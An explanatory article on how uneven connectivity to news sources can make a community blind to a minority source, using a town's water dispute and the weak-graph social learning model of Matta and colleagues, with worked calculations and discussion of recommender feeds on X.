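# Filter Bubbles from Uneven Source Connectivity: How a Group Can Become Blind to a Minority Information Source

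## Sources, feeds and the claim about group blindness

A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information that arises when something, usually an algorithm, selects what a person sees. Most writing on the subject concerns individuals. A smaller, more mathematical body of work concerns whole communities. Its stronger claim is that a group that hears one source far more than others can settle on that source's view and stop responding to the rest, even though nobody in the group has decided to ignore them.

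In a hypothetical town with two news outlets, the Courier reports that the drinking water is safe and the Gazette reports that it is contaminated. Nobody has blocked the Gazette or thinks it a bad paper, but residents' news feeds carry on average nine Courier items for each Gazette item. Residents also talk to each other about what they read. The claim is that the whole town may adopt the Courier's view, including the few residents who read both outlets equally, and that the Gazette's reports will still arrive every week but have no effect on the town's final view. The Courier may well be right about the water, but the town would have adopted its view even if it were wrong.

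### Sources, receivers and connection weights

The two outlets are *sources*, which send information to the community and take little or none back. A celebrity whose followers read every post closely is a source in the same sense. The residents are *receivers*, who hear both the sources and one another. Each receiver divides her attention, and the share that goes directly to one source or one fellow member is a *connection weight*. Her weights add to one. A typical resident might give 0.45 of her attention to the Courier, 0.05 to the Gazette and 0.5 to her neighbours.

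What the neighbours talk about also comes from the outlets, so these direct weights understate each outlet's influence. If everyone in town splits their attention this way, the neighbours' half carries the same nine-to-one mix, and in the long run the Courier accounts for 0.9 of everything the resident hears. This total, which includes what arrives directly and what arrives through other people, is the source's *aggregate influence*.

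A resident might read both outlets equally, giving each 0.1 of her attention, and give the other 0.8 to her neighbours. The Courier's aggregate influence on her is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, so her even reading does little to balance the two outlets' influence. The Gazette is the *minority source* for her, as for everyone else, because its aggregate influence is smaller. The term does not imply that the Gazette represents a social minority.

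The idea that such a town could go blind to the Gazette comes from a mathematical model of a community with one-way sources. *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs* (Matta, Bordignon and colleagues, 2019) presents the model with a simulated case called "How filter bubbles build a majority". From here on, *blindness to a source* means that the source still reaches a group but no longer affects which view the group settles on.

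### How a feed sets the weights

A *recommender feed* is a stream of items that an algorithm chooses and orders by predicting what each user will respond to. It can shift connection weights by suggesting accounts to follow, inserting posts from accounts the user does not follow, and ranking the posts it has gathered. These mechanisms are easiest to see on X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of its code.

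Suggestions about whom to follow matter because a follow lasts. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions in autumn 2022 with twenty automated accounts, each of which began by following a single candidate for the US Senate. Half of the accounts then followed whomever Twitter suggested, while the other half ignored the suggestions and followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted. Following retweets produced the narrower circle. Among accounts that started from a Republican, those that took Twitter's suggestions ended with about 20 per cent right-leaning contacts, against 79 per cent for those that followed retweets and 43 per cent for a sample of the candidates' real followers. The gap was smaller on the Democratic side, and with about five accounts in each group the exact figures are unreliable.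 Still, the result suggests that follow suggestions do not always tilt the weights towards what a person already reads.

The posts a feed displays can also lead users to follow accounts. In an experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that exposure to the algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after switching the algorithm off. A feed's effect on the weights can therefore last after the feed is switched off.

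Inserted posts reach people who never chose the source. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the code that X released in 2025 assembles the "For You" timeline. The code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, whom it finds through about 35 routes. It then multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and the score of any reply by 0.75, so a stranger's reply keeps 0.5625 of its original score. These settings favour sources the user has already picked, but they are defaults, and X can override them on its live service without outsiders knowing.

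X published a rewritten system in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. According to the notes accompanying the code (X, 2026), the system represents the user's past reactions as one list of numbers and each post as another, and retrieves the strangers' posts whose lists best match the user's. A resident who has mostly reacted to Courier stories should therefore tend to get strangers' posts that resemble those stories.

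Ranking then decides which candidates the user is likely to see at all. For each post, a model predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, and so on, and the post's score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. The system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. If a resident has been liking Courier stories, the system predicts a higher probability that she will like the next one and places it higher in her feed.

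One step works in the opposite direction by lowering the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, to keep X's feed diverse. But the adjustment applies to each author separately, so it does not limit repetition when ten people each write up the Courier's story in their own words. The strength of the whole mechanism in the 2025 version is unknown, because the 30 ranking weights that Bekavac and Mayer counted in the release were all set to zero as placeholders.

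A feed controls what appears on the screen, but the reader decides what to read. If nine out of ten items come from one source, that source may get more or less than nine tenths of her attention, so a count of items is at best an estimate of a connection weight.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The term "filter bubble" comes from the internet activist Eli Pariser, who was writing the book of that name when Parramore interviewed him in October 2010. *Eli Pariser on the future of the Internet* (Parramore, 2010) records his definition of it as a "personal ecosystem of information" that algorithms have catered "to who they think you are". In Pariser's best-known example, two friends searched Google for "BP" in the spring of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. One got links about investing in the company, and the other got news of the oil spill. Pariser presumed that their earlier searches explained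 the difference, but two people and one search term cannot establish that.

An *echo chamber* is a group whose members mostly hear one another's agreement, whatever the cause. People can build one without an algorithm, by befriending those who think like them or by avoiding news they dislike. Duskin and colleagues treat filter bubbles as one possible contributor to echo chambers, and their audit shows why the two terms should be kept distinct. The accounts that took Twitter's suggestions ended up in dense networks of people who followed each other back, as in an echo chamber, but these networks were more politically mixed than those of the other accounts.

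The town's residents are already in a filter bubble when the water dispute begins, because their feeds are lopsided, even though their opinions vary. If they later converge on the Courier's view and keep affirming it to one another, they are also in an echo chamber.

### Separate bubbles and shared ones

Pariser worried that people would drift apart. In *The Filter Bubble*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Pariser (2011) listed three new features of the bubble: it is unique, invisible and passive. Pariser also called it "unique and constructed just for you" in an interview with The Marginalian (2011). If every resident of a town has a different bubble, the result is *fragmentation*, in which neighbours cannot agree on what happened yesterday and their quarrels are visible.

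The claim about the Courier and the Gazette drops the word "unique" because everyone's feed tilts the same way. The danger is *lock-in*, where the whole group settles on one view and further evidence from the minority source does not shift it. The town then looks harmonious to its residents because they rarely argue, and a resident who doubts her opinion and checks it with people she trusts will hear that she is right.

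Fragmentation is also much easier to discover than a shared bubble. Pariser could point to it by having two friends run the same search and comparing their results. Two residents of the locked-in town who tried this would find nearly identical pages and might conclude that nothing was filtering their news. In an interview for The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), Pariser said that people cannot tell how unusual their bubble is because they cannot see anyone else's. When neighbours share a bubble, they would have to compare theirs with another town's. If that town has locked in on a different outlet, the region is fragmented even though there is no division within either town.

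A *personalised* feed can give everyone the same bubble if the users are alike, since similar histories lead to similar predictions, or if the algorithm favours some kind of content for everybody. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found signs of the latter on X. In the weeks after the 2024 US election, they ran 1,120 accounts, each operated by a language model playing one of 14 invented users, and compared the algorithmic feed with the chronological one. The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts for left-leaning and right-leaning users alike. It also suppressed left-leaning posts for right-leaning users, which is the kind of tailoring Pariser had in mind. Because software ran the accounts, the study does not show how the feed affected real readers' views.

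### Beliefs and evidence

In this literature, a belief is a set of probabilities, one for each rival hypothesis, that sum to 1. A resident with no opinion about the water might give 0.5 to "safe" and 0.5 to "contaminated". When evidence arrives, she applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

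Suppose a water sample tests clean 80 per cent of the time if the supply is safe and 40 per cent of the time if it is contaminated. A woman starts out thinking the two are equally likely. After one clean sample, her values are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "safe" and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for "contaminated", which rescale to probabilities of two thirds and one third. Each clean sample doubles the odds that the water is safe, so after a second one the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

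Suppose that every Courier item doubles those odds and every Gazette item halves them, so that items from the two outlets are equally persuasive. After ten items in the town's usual mix, the odds have doubled nine times and halved once, which puts them at 256 to 1, a probability of more than 99.6 per cent. After twenty items they are 65,536 to 1. The resident has not been closed-minded, since each Gazette item moved her odds by the same factor as each Courier item. The Gazette cannot catch up while the mix stays the same, but she never becomes completely certain, because a positive probability multiplied by another positive number cannot reach zero.

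This arithmetic counts every item as independent evidence, which is a strong assumption. A resident who knew that all nine Courier items came from the same laboratory test would count them once. If she knew that her feed ran nine to one, she could allow for that too. The claim about group blindness therefore applies to people who do not fully correct for repetition and selection. The bubble's invisibility matters because a skew is hard to correct for when people cannot see it, and harder still when their neighbours repeat the same stories as if they had found them independently.

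### Three questions

**Are connections uneven?** Researchers can answer this by counting, using audits of feeds, records of what people open, and surveys of where they get their news. Published code alone is not enough. Bekavac and Mayer could show that a mechanism exists in the code X released, but could not tell whether it runs on the live service or how it affects anyone's timeline.

Counting what people read cannot show whether uneven connections change their beliefs, because people who read mostly the Courier may have chosen it for agreeing with them. To find out, researchers have to assign the feeds themselves, ideally at random, and then compare opinions. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) likewise says that experiments with assigned feeds can identify causes, while an outside audit without the platform's cooperation can describe exposure and should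 claim only correlation. Uneven connections may also turn out not to change beliefs. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Nyhan and colleagues that cutting like-minded content in people's feeds did not measurably change their attitudes. Pariser, too, had come to think it naive to expect that more Fox News would make a liberal more sympathetic to conservatives. He told The Markup that the liberal often sees the most inflammatory item and thinks worse of the channel than before.

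To test whether uneven connections can determine the view of a whole community, an experiment has to treat the group as the unit of study. Changing the feeds of scattered volunteers does not settle the question, because their friends and neighbours go on reading what they read before. A 2022 study by Huszár and colleagues, using Twitter's own data, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* points out that the study found the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but detected no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification.

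To test lock-in directly, researchers would give groups different mixes of sources, wait for each group to settle, and then introduce new evidence from the minority source to see whether the group changes its view. Agreement alone would prove little, because groups also agree when the evidence is good. Few experiments come close to this design, which is why so much of the case for lock-in rests on mathematical models. Researchers can use models to work out which connection weights and listening habits would produce lock-in, but they can only find out whether people have those habits through experiments.

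## A mathematical model of a community fed by one-way sources

The mathematical case for lock-in comes from signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts information from noisy measurements. Researchers in this field study networks of "agents", which may be people, robots or weather sensors, and ask what the agents will conclude if each keeps taking measurements and sharing its opinion with its neighbours. In the model that Matta and colleagues published in its final form in 2020, some agents send opinions to others but receive none. Matta, Bordignon and Sayed (2025), in the open-access textbook *Social Learning*, place the same result within a general theory of how opinions form on networks.

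### One round of learning

The agents want to know which of a fixed list of hypotheses is true. In the town with the water dispute, the two hypotheses are "safe" and "contaminated", and everyone starts by giving each a positive probability. In every round, each agent looks at new evidence of her own and then listens to others.

The evidence is private. A resident might test her own tap, while an outlet might pay a laboratory. The resident uses Bayes' rule to update her belief to what Matta and colleagues call an intermediate belief. Suppose a water test comes back clean 80 per cent of the time if the supply is safe and 20 per cent of the time if it is contaminated. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the supply is safe by four, and a dirty one divides them by four.

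Next she hears the intermediate beliefs of the people she listens to and merges them by *log-linear combination*. She averages the logarithms of their probabilities, using her connection weights, and turns the result back into probabilities:

new belief in θ ∝ exp( Σ weight on neighbour × log of neighbour's intermediate belief in θ )

θ stands for any one of the hypotheses, and ∝ means that she rescales the results to add up to 1. The rule is a weighted geometric mean. With only two hypotheses, her new log-odds are the weighted average of her neighbours' log-odds. If she gives half her attention to a neighbour who puts the odds on "safe" at 16 to 1 and half to one who puts them at 1 to 1, her new odds are 4 to 1.

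The rule may look like an odd thing to attribute to people, but there are reasons for it. Matta and colleagues point out that in many detection problems the best statistic is a weighted sum of log-likelihoods, and that agents who combine logarithms can learn faster. There is also an argument from first principles. When there are at least three hypotheses, the geometric mean is the only continuous rule that meets four conditions:

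- The names of the hypotheses make no difference.
- If everyone holds the same belief, the merged belief is that belief.
- If one person becomes more confident in a hypothesis and less confident in the others, the merged belief moves the same way.
- The merged odds between two hypotheses depend only on each person's odds between those two.

The fourth condition is the most open to dispute. Replacing it with a different one leads to linear combination, for which the result below does not hold.

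A perfect reasoner would use neither rule. To treat a neighbour's opinion as evidence in the proper Bayesian way, a resident would need to know what the neighbour had observed and how reliable it was. Residents can combine opinions log-linearly without knowing either, which makes this rule more plausible as a description of ordinary people. They also don't check whether the opinions they hear rest on evidence they have already counted.

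### Who listens to whom

Outlets differ from residents in their place in the network, which is a *weak graph*, meaning that information flows from sources to receivers but not back. A source may be one person or a group, such as a newsroom. For a group, Matta and colleagues require that every member can reach every other, directly or through other members, and that at least one member gives some weight to her own view. Separate sources do not listen to each other. If they did, the model would treat them as one larger source.

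A community with two sources and two receivers is enough to show how this works. Receiver 1 gives 0.6 of her attention to source A, 0.1 to source B and 0.3 to receiver 2. Receiver 2 gives 0.2 to each source and 0.6 to receiver 1. Each source is a single outlet influenced only by itself.

| Attention given to | by source A | by source B | by receiver 1 | by receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
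| Source B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Receiver 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Receiver 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every column adds up to 1. The table is the model's matrix of connection weights, A, and it falls into four blocks:

| | Sources listening | Receivers listening |
|---|---|---|
| To sources | A_S | A_SR |
| To receivers | 0 | A_R |

The block of zeros makes the graph weak. A_SR holds the direct links from sources to receivers, and A_R holds the links among receivers.

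### Aggregate influence as a sum over paths

Source A reaches receiver 1 directly, but it also reaches her through receiver 2, who listens to source A as well. Write x₁ and x₂ for A's aggregate influence on the two receivers. Each receiver gets A's direct share plus whatever her neighbour passes on:

x₁ = 0.6 + 0.3 x₂

x₂ = 0.2 + 0.6 x₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x₁ = 0.66 + 0.18 x₁, so x₁ = 0.66 / 0.82, or about 0.80. Then x₂ is about 0.68. Source B supplies the rest, about 0.20 for receiver 1 and 0.32 for receiver 2. Although receiver 2 has exactly balanced direct links, more than two thirds of her long-run input comes from source A.

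For a community of any size, Matta and colleagues write the solution in one line:

W = A_SR (I − A_R)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of W is the influence of one source member on one receiver. The inverse looks forbidding, but it is shorthand for an endless sum:

W = A_SR (I + A_R + A_R² + A_R³ + …)

The first term counts the direct links from sources to receivers. The next counts routes that also pass along one link between receivers, then routes with two such links, and so on. The weight of a route is the product of the connection weights along it. For source A and receiver 1, the direct link contributes 0.6. The route through receiver 2 contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The route that goes to receiver 1, then to receiver 2 and back, contributes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108. The five shortest routes add up to 0.798, and all longer routes together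 add less than 0.01.

For receiver 2, the largest contribution comes from source A through her neighbour, receiver 1. This route is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while her direct link to source A is worth 0.2.

We can also understand W by imagining that receiver 2 traces an opinion back to its source. She goes to someone she heard, then to someone that person heard, choosing at each step in proportion to the weights. The search may move back and forth between the two receivers, but it eventually stops at a source, because a source listens only to itself. It ends at source A about 68% of the time.

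When a source is a newsroom, its total influence is the sum of its members' entries in W. The members' relative influence within the newsroom matters only if they use different kinds of data or interpret their data differently. In that case, a second matrix divides the newsroom's influence among them according to how much their colleagues listen to them.

### Where the beliefs end up

What a receiver will believe depends on both the influence of its sources and the strength of their evidence, which varies from source to source. The model measures the strength of evidence with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a given hypothesis, this is the average, over the data a source receives, of the logarithm of each observation's true probability divided by its probability under the hypothesis. A divergence of zero means that the hypothesis fits the source's data perfectly, and larger values mean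 a worse fit.

The theorem that Matta and colleagues prove combines the two ingredients. For receiver k and hypothesis θ, define

D_k(θ) = Σ (influence of source on k × divergence of that source's data from θ)

As the number of rounds grows, receiver k's belief in the hypothesis with the smallest D_k tends to 1, with probability one. Her belief in every other hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its D_k and the smallest D_k. The theorem assumes that all the divergences are finite, every starting belief is positive, and one hypothesis has a strictly smaller D_k than the others.

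Returning to the water, let source A's tests come back clean 80 per cent of the time and source B's 20 per cent of the time. The outlets may be sampling different pumps, or one of them may be inventing its results, since the model allows for fake data. Source A's data fit "safe" perfectly, so that divergence is zero. Their divergence from "contaminated" is 0.8 × log 4 − 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.83. Source B's figures are the mirror image. For a receiver on whom source A has aggregate influence x, therefore,

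D("safe") = (1 − x) × 0.83

D("contaminated") = x × 0.83

"Safe" has the smaller value whenever x is above one half. Source A's influence is 0.80 on receiver 1 and 0.68 on receiver 2, so both become certain that the water is safe. The cut-off of one half depends on having two hypotheses and equally informative sources. In an example from the same paper with an added compromise hypothesis, the cut-off rises to 0.75.

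Source B's tests still make both receivers slower to become certain. If source A were the only outlet, receiver 2's log-odds on "safe" would rise by 0.83 a round in the long run. With source B's opposing evidence, they rise by about 0.30. But source B's tests don't change what either receiver becomes certain of, so both receivers are blind to source B.

Receiver 2 would reach the same outcome if she gave receiver 1 any other positive weight instead of 0.6. If she splits her direct attention equally between the sources and gives a share w to her neighbour, source A's influence on her is 0.5 + w(x₁ − 0.5), which is above one half for any positive w as long as her neighbour leans towards A. In this two-hypothesis case, reading both outlets equally therefore does not protect someone who also listens to a neighbour who favours one of them.

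Receivers can reach different conclusions. A receiver whose own links and neighbours' links favour source B could become just as certain that the water is contaminated. Under the theorem, each receiver becomes certain, but they all agree only when the same hypothesis has the smallest D_k for everybody.

### Why the receivers' own evidence drops out

D_k does not depend on the receivers' own data. According to the theorem, a resident who tests her tap every week for the rest of her life will reach the same verdict she would have reached without testing it. Matta and colleagues call this "mind control". *Learning Graph Influence from Social Interactions* (2020), a companion paper, states more bluntly that dominant senders can push receivers towards wrong beliefs whatever the receivers observe for themselves.

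This happens because evidence from a receiver's test loses weight after its first round. When receiver 1 tests her tap, the result goes into her intermediate belief, and receiver 2 takes it up with weight 0.6. In the following round, receiver 1 hears it back with weight 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Two rounds later, its weight in her belief is 0.18², or about 0.03, and it keeps shrinking because the receivers keep averaging it with fresh opinions from the sources. Source A gives all its attention to itself, so the result of its own test stays in its belief at full strength and feeds into the receivers' beliefs again in every later round.

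A receiver's log-odds are the sum of these contributions. Her own old tests carry almost no weight, so her tests add up to a roughly fixed amount however many she makes. The sources' old tests keep their weight, so their total grows in proportion to time. The table follows receiver 2, assuming that her tests and receiver 1's come back clean only 20 per cent of the time, as source B's do. It also assumes that everyone starts at even odds and that each round brings exactly average evidence. The two middle columns show contributions to her log-odds on "safe".

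| Round | From the sources | From both receivers' own tests | Receiver 2's belief in "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.74 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.79 | −0.77 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 2.61 | −0.79 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 5.65 | −0.79 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 29.99 | −0.79 | above 0.999999 |

For the first three rounds, receiver 2 leans towards "contaminated", as her tests suggest she should. From the fourth round on, she leans the other way. By then the combined contribution of the receivers' own tests is close to its maximum, which is slightly less than the 0.83 that one average test contributes on its own. With real, random results the figures would fluctuate, but the receivers' contribution would still not grow.

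Matta and colleagues compare this to herd behaviour, in which people choose to ignore what they know and follow the most influential group. The comparison is a little misleading, because no receiver in the model ignores anything. Each one applies Bayes' rule correctly to every test, but loses the information at the listening stage, when she replaces her belief with an average and keeps no separate record of what she has found out herself.

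Trusting herself more would help a receiver only to a limited extent. If she listens only to the sources and herself, and gives herself a weight s, her own tests can contribute at most s / (1 − s) times the value of one test. That limit is nine tests' worth at a weight of 0.9 and ninety-nine at 0.99. It is finite for any weight below 1. A receiver who gives herself a weight of 1 listens to no one else, which makes her a source.

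How well this applies to people therefore depends heavily on their memory. A resident who kept all her test results and weighed them together against the news each time would not behave like a receiver in this model.

### When the sources agree

The mechanism called "mind control" can also help receivers. If every source draws its data from the true state of the world, the true hypothesis has a divergence of zero for all of them, so its D_k is also zero and no other hypothesis can have a lower value. The receiver then learns the truth whatever her weights, even if her own tests are useless, provided that for each false hypothesis at least one source reaching her supplies data that distinguish it from the truth. Getting nine items in ten from the Courier would not prevent this. Uneven connections decide the outcome only when the sources' data support different hypotheses.

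Receivers can even learn more than any one source knows. Suppose the town has to choose between "safe", "lead" and "bacteria" for its water, and the truth is "safe". The Courier tests only for lead and the Gazette only for bacteria, so each can rule out one contaminant but neither can establish that the water is safe. A resident who hears both will settle on "safe". She needs some connection to the minority source, but a weak one is enough if she has enough time.

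### Working back from beliefs to influence

The same equations can be used to infer a source's influence from changes in a receiver's beliefs. An observer who saw receiver 2's log-odds on "safe" rise by 0.304 a round, and who knew that the sources' divergences were 0.83, could work out that source A's influence on her was 0.68 without seeing any of her connections. Matta and colleagues show that this inference needs at least as many hypotheses as there are sources, so with a yes-or-no question an observer can separate the influence of at most two sources.

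Even with enough hypotheses, the method works only if the sources' data differ from one another in ways that are not too regular. The observer must also know the divergences at least approximately, and nobody knows them for a real news outlet.

### The assumptions, and which ones a platform breaks

Matta and colleagues describe the weak graph as a convenient approximation to some real networks. Several of its assumptions fail on any social media platform, though some of these failures matter more than others.

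The most harmless requirement is that every receiving group have a link to every source. Many people on a platform never encounter some outlets, even second-hand, but the general theory requires only a path to each receiving group from at least one source. A source with no path to a receiver has zero influence on her.

Sources in the model take no feedback from receivers, whereas real outlets watch their audience figures and read replies. Matta and colleagues suggest extending the model with some limited feedback, and even a small amount changes how it behaves. If source A gives 1 per cent of its attention to receiver 1, and source B gives 1 per cent to receiver 2, every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly. In such a network, all the agents end up minimising the same weighted average of divergences. Source A's data have a weight of about 0.77 in that average, source B's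 about 0.22, and the receivers' own tests just under 0.02. The receivers' evidence no longer drops out completely, but it remains far too weak to change the result. The larger change is to source B, the minority source, which source A can now influence through the receivers. Source B eventually becomes certain that the water is safe, despite its own laboratory results.

The model also assumes fixed weights, which is the assumption that platforms most clearly violate. A feed like X's, which picks strangers' posts by matching them to a user's past reactions, can change her weights every time she reacts to something. If her reactions depend on her beliefs, so do the weights, and W no longer describes the long run. The theorem then applies, at best, to periods when the feed is stable.

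The model also keeps fixed the true state of the water and the kind of data each source receives. In the preface to their book, Matta and colleagues warn that the traditional methods produce "stubborn agents" who are slow to respond when circumstances change. Suppose that after 100 rounds of the water dispute, source A's tests switch to showing contamination, so that both outlets now have the same kind of results. Receiver 2 then takes about 37 more rounds to return to even odds, and receiver 1 takes about 61. If the switch came after 1,000 rounds, the waits would be roughly ten times as long, because the receivers would have more accumulated evidence to overcome. Shumovskaia, Ntemos and colleagues (2022) studied a setting where both the network and the true hypothesis can change, using an adaptive learning rule, a type of rule that gives more weight to new data than to old.

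The theorem also describes what happens after unlimited time, while a town has to decide about its water by some date. This hardly matters in the main example, where receiver 2 is 99 per cent sure by round 20, but it matters a great deal when influence is close to the cut-off. If receiver 2 gave her neighbour only 0.01 of her attention and divided the rest equally between the outlets, source A's influence on her would be 0.5025. Under the theorem, she would still eventually become certain of "safe". But her odds would take about 170 rounds to double on average, and chance variation in the test results would outweigh that drift for some 35,000 rounds, or nearly a century at one round a day. For practical purposes she would be undecided, or would swing back and forth, so the claim that any lopsided neighbour is enough to decide the matter holds only over a period longer than her lifetime.

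The model also treats each round's data as independent of all earlier data, as the sum with the Courier's and the Gazette's items did, so a receiver counts a repeated story as new evidence each time. Agents in the model share their full beliefs, with a probability for every hypothesis, whereas people mostly share a link or a sentence in favour of one view. The textbook has methods for agents who share only part of what they believe.

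## How uneven the connections must be

When a dispute has only two sides and the sources are equally informative, a source needs just over half of the aggregate influence on a receiver to win her over. Matta and colleagues also analyzed a dispute where a compromise is possible, and found that the stronger source then needs a much larger lead.

### Two rival figures and a compromise

Suppose the town is arguing about whether its water contains 20, 25 or 30 milligrams of nitrate per litre. Single readings have a standard deviation of 5, so neighbouring figures are one standard deviation apart. The Courier's readings average 20 and the Gazette's average 30. Apart from the nitrate, Matta and colleagues use the same example, with two groups of sources that hold opposite views, one group of receivers, and a middle hypothesis (here 25) that no source promotes.

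For bell-curve data like these, the divergence between a source's data and a hypothesis is half the squared distance between them, measured in standard deviations. The Courier's data therefore have a divergence of 0 from the figure 20, 0.5 from 25 and 2 from 30. The Gazette's values are the same in reverse. If x is the Courier's aggregate influence on a receiver, her weighted divergences are

D(20) = 2(1 − x)

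D(25) = 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5

D(30) = 2x

She becomes certain of the figure with the smallest value. The Courier's figure has a smaller value than the compromise only if 2(1 − x) is below 0.5, so x must exceed 0.75. By the same reasoning, she becomes certain of the Gazette's figure only if x is below 0.25. If x is between 0.25 and 0.75, she becomes certain of 25.

The compromise does well because the distances are squared. A figure one step away from both outlets has a divergence of 0.5 from each, while a figure that matches one outlet's reading has a divergence of 2 from the other. In this example the receiver always ends up with the figure closest to the influence-weighted average of the readings, which is 30 − 10x. At x = 0.75 that average is 22.5, halfway between the Courier's figure and the compromise.

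In the earlier four-member network, source A had influences of 0.80 and 0.68 on the two receivers. Receiver 1 would still adopt A's view, but receiver 2, who has balanced direct links, would now settle on the compromise. So balanced reading gives some protection here, but only to people who don't rely too heavily on their neighbours. If a resident reads both outlets equally and gives a share w of her attention to neighbours on whom the Courier's influence is 0.9, its influence on her is 0.5 + 0.4w, which exceeds 0.75 once w is above 0.625. The even-handed reader who gave her neighbours 0.8 of her attention would still follow the Courier.

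### Three simulated communities

Matta and colleagues simulated three communities with these hypotheses. They linked each receiver to individual sources at random, with a probability that could differ between the two source groups. Each receiver gave equal weight to every source she was linked to, and the receivers also listened to one another.

The first case, "How majorities build a majority", has one source group three times as large as the other and a link probability of 0.5 for both. Two thirds of the receivers ended up with the larger group's view. Agent 19, one of the exceptions, became certain of the middle view, although the larger group's aggregate influence on this agent was 0.6885. More than two thirds of the influence was not enough. (The 2019 preprint by Matta and colleagues has a different exception, agent 17, with a figure of 0.645.)

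In the filter-bubble case, the groups are the same size, but the link probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Every receiver adopted the view of the better-connected group. In the third case, "Truth is somewhere in between", the groups are also the same size, but both link probabilities are 0.5. The receivers whose beliefs the paper plots all became certain of the middle view.

A short calculation accounts for all three outcomes. If the groups have N₁ and N₂ members and link probabilities p₁ and p₂, a receiver can expect about N₁p₁ links to the first group and N₂p₂ to the second. The first group's expected share of her source links is roughly

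N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂)

| Case | Relative sizes | Link probabilities | Expected share of first group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 to 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | Two thirds follow the first group |
| Filter bubble | 1 to 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | All follow the first group |
| Balance | 1 to 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Middle view |

The majority case is exactly at the threshold, so small chance differences in links decide each receiver's view. Suppose the groups had twelve and four members. A receiver with links to six of the twelve and two of the four would have a direct share of exactly 0.75. One more link to the larger group would raise it to 0.78, and one more to the smaller group would lower it to 0.67. The receivers' conversations pull them all towards the community's average, but that average is also close to 0.75, so talking does not move them clearly to one side of the threshold.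 A split was likely, and the exact fraction of two thirds has no special meaning.

In the filter-bubble case, conversation makes the result more uniform. With four members in each group, about 15 per cent of receivers would have direct links that favour the better-connected group by three to one or less. But their neighbours' mix averages about nine to one, which tends to push them over the threshold too.

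In this example, the connections must be uneven by more than three to one. A source group can reach that ratio through a higher link probability or greater numbers, because only the product of size and link probability matters. A group half the size of its rival needs more than six times the link probability. On a platform, a campaign could therefore gain as much by tripling its number of accounts as by getting the feed to show its existing accounts to three times as many people, provided readers treat the extra accounts as separate sources.

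Better evidence can make up for weaker connections. Suppose the Gazette hires a laboratory that halves the scatter of its readings, and the Gazette accounts for the added precision. All the divergences of its data then quadruple, and the Courier needs a ratio of more than twelve to one for the town to settle on its figure. At nine to one, the town would settle on the compromise.

These three random networks, one for each case, illustrate a theorem that Matta and colleagues had already proved, but they add no evidence about how people behave.

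### How quickly the compromise disappears

A receiver on whom the Courier's influence is above 0.75 still takes time to rule out the middle figure. Her log-odds on 20 against 25 rise in the long run by the difference between the two weighted divergences:

0.5 − 2(1 − x) = 2x − 1.5 per round

The table shows how long it would take, on average, to get from even odds to 100 to 1.

| Courier's influence | Rise in log-odds per round | Rounds to reach 100 to 1 |
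|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.02 | 230 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 |

Reducing the Courier's influence from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the receiver three times slower to dismiss the compromise. With a single outlet on each side, it also lengthens the period in which random scatter in the readings outweighs the steady drift, from about 9 rounds to nearly 70. A resident at 0.8 who follows the news daily could therefore look undecided for two months.

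The Gazette's own figure disappears much sooner. At an influence of 0.9, the odds on 20 against 30 reach 100 to 1 in about three rounds, and at 0.8 in about four. So for most of the time a resident appears to be weighing the matter, she is choosing between the Courier's figure and the compromise. Agent 10 in the 2019 preprint's simulated filter-bubble case is an example of such a slow receiver. It preferred the middle view for the first half of the run before joining the others, as one would expect of an agent only slightly above the threshold.

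The speed also depends on how far apart the rival claims are. If neighbouring figures were two standard deviations apart instead of one, every rate in the table would be four times as high. The threshold would stay at 0.75, because all the weighted divergences would grow by the same factor.

### Certainty in a view that no source holds

Matta and colleagues interpret the middle view as caution. They write that a receiver who hears conflicting claims "prefers to be agnostic and stays in the middle", and they compare her to someone who gets tips for both football teams and bets on a draw.

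But an agnostic resident would keep some belief in both 20 and 30, whereas the receiver in the model ends up practically certain of 25 and gives almost no probability to the figures that the two outlets have evidence for. A draw is also a definite result, and both teams' supporters can think it unlikely. Someone with good tips for each side has reason to be unsure who will win, but hardly any reason to be sure of a draw.

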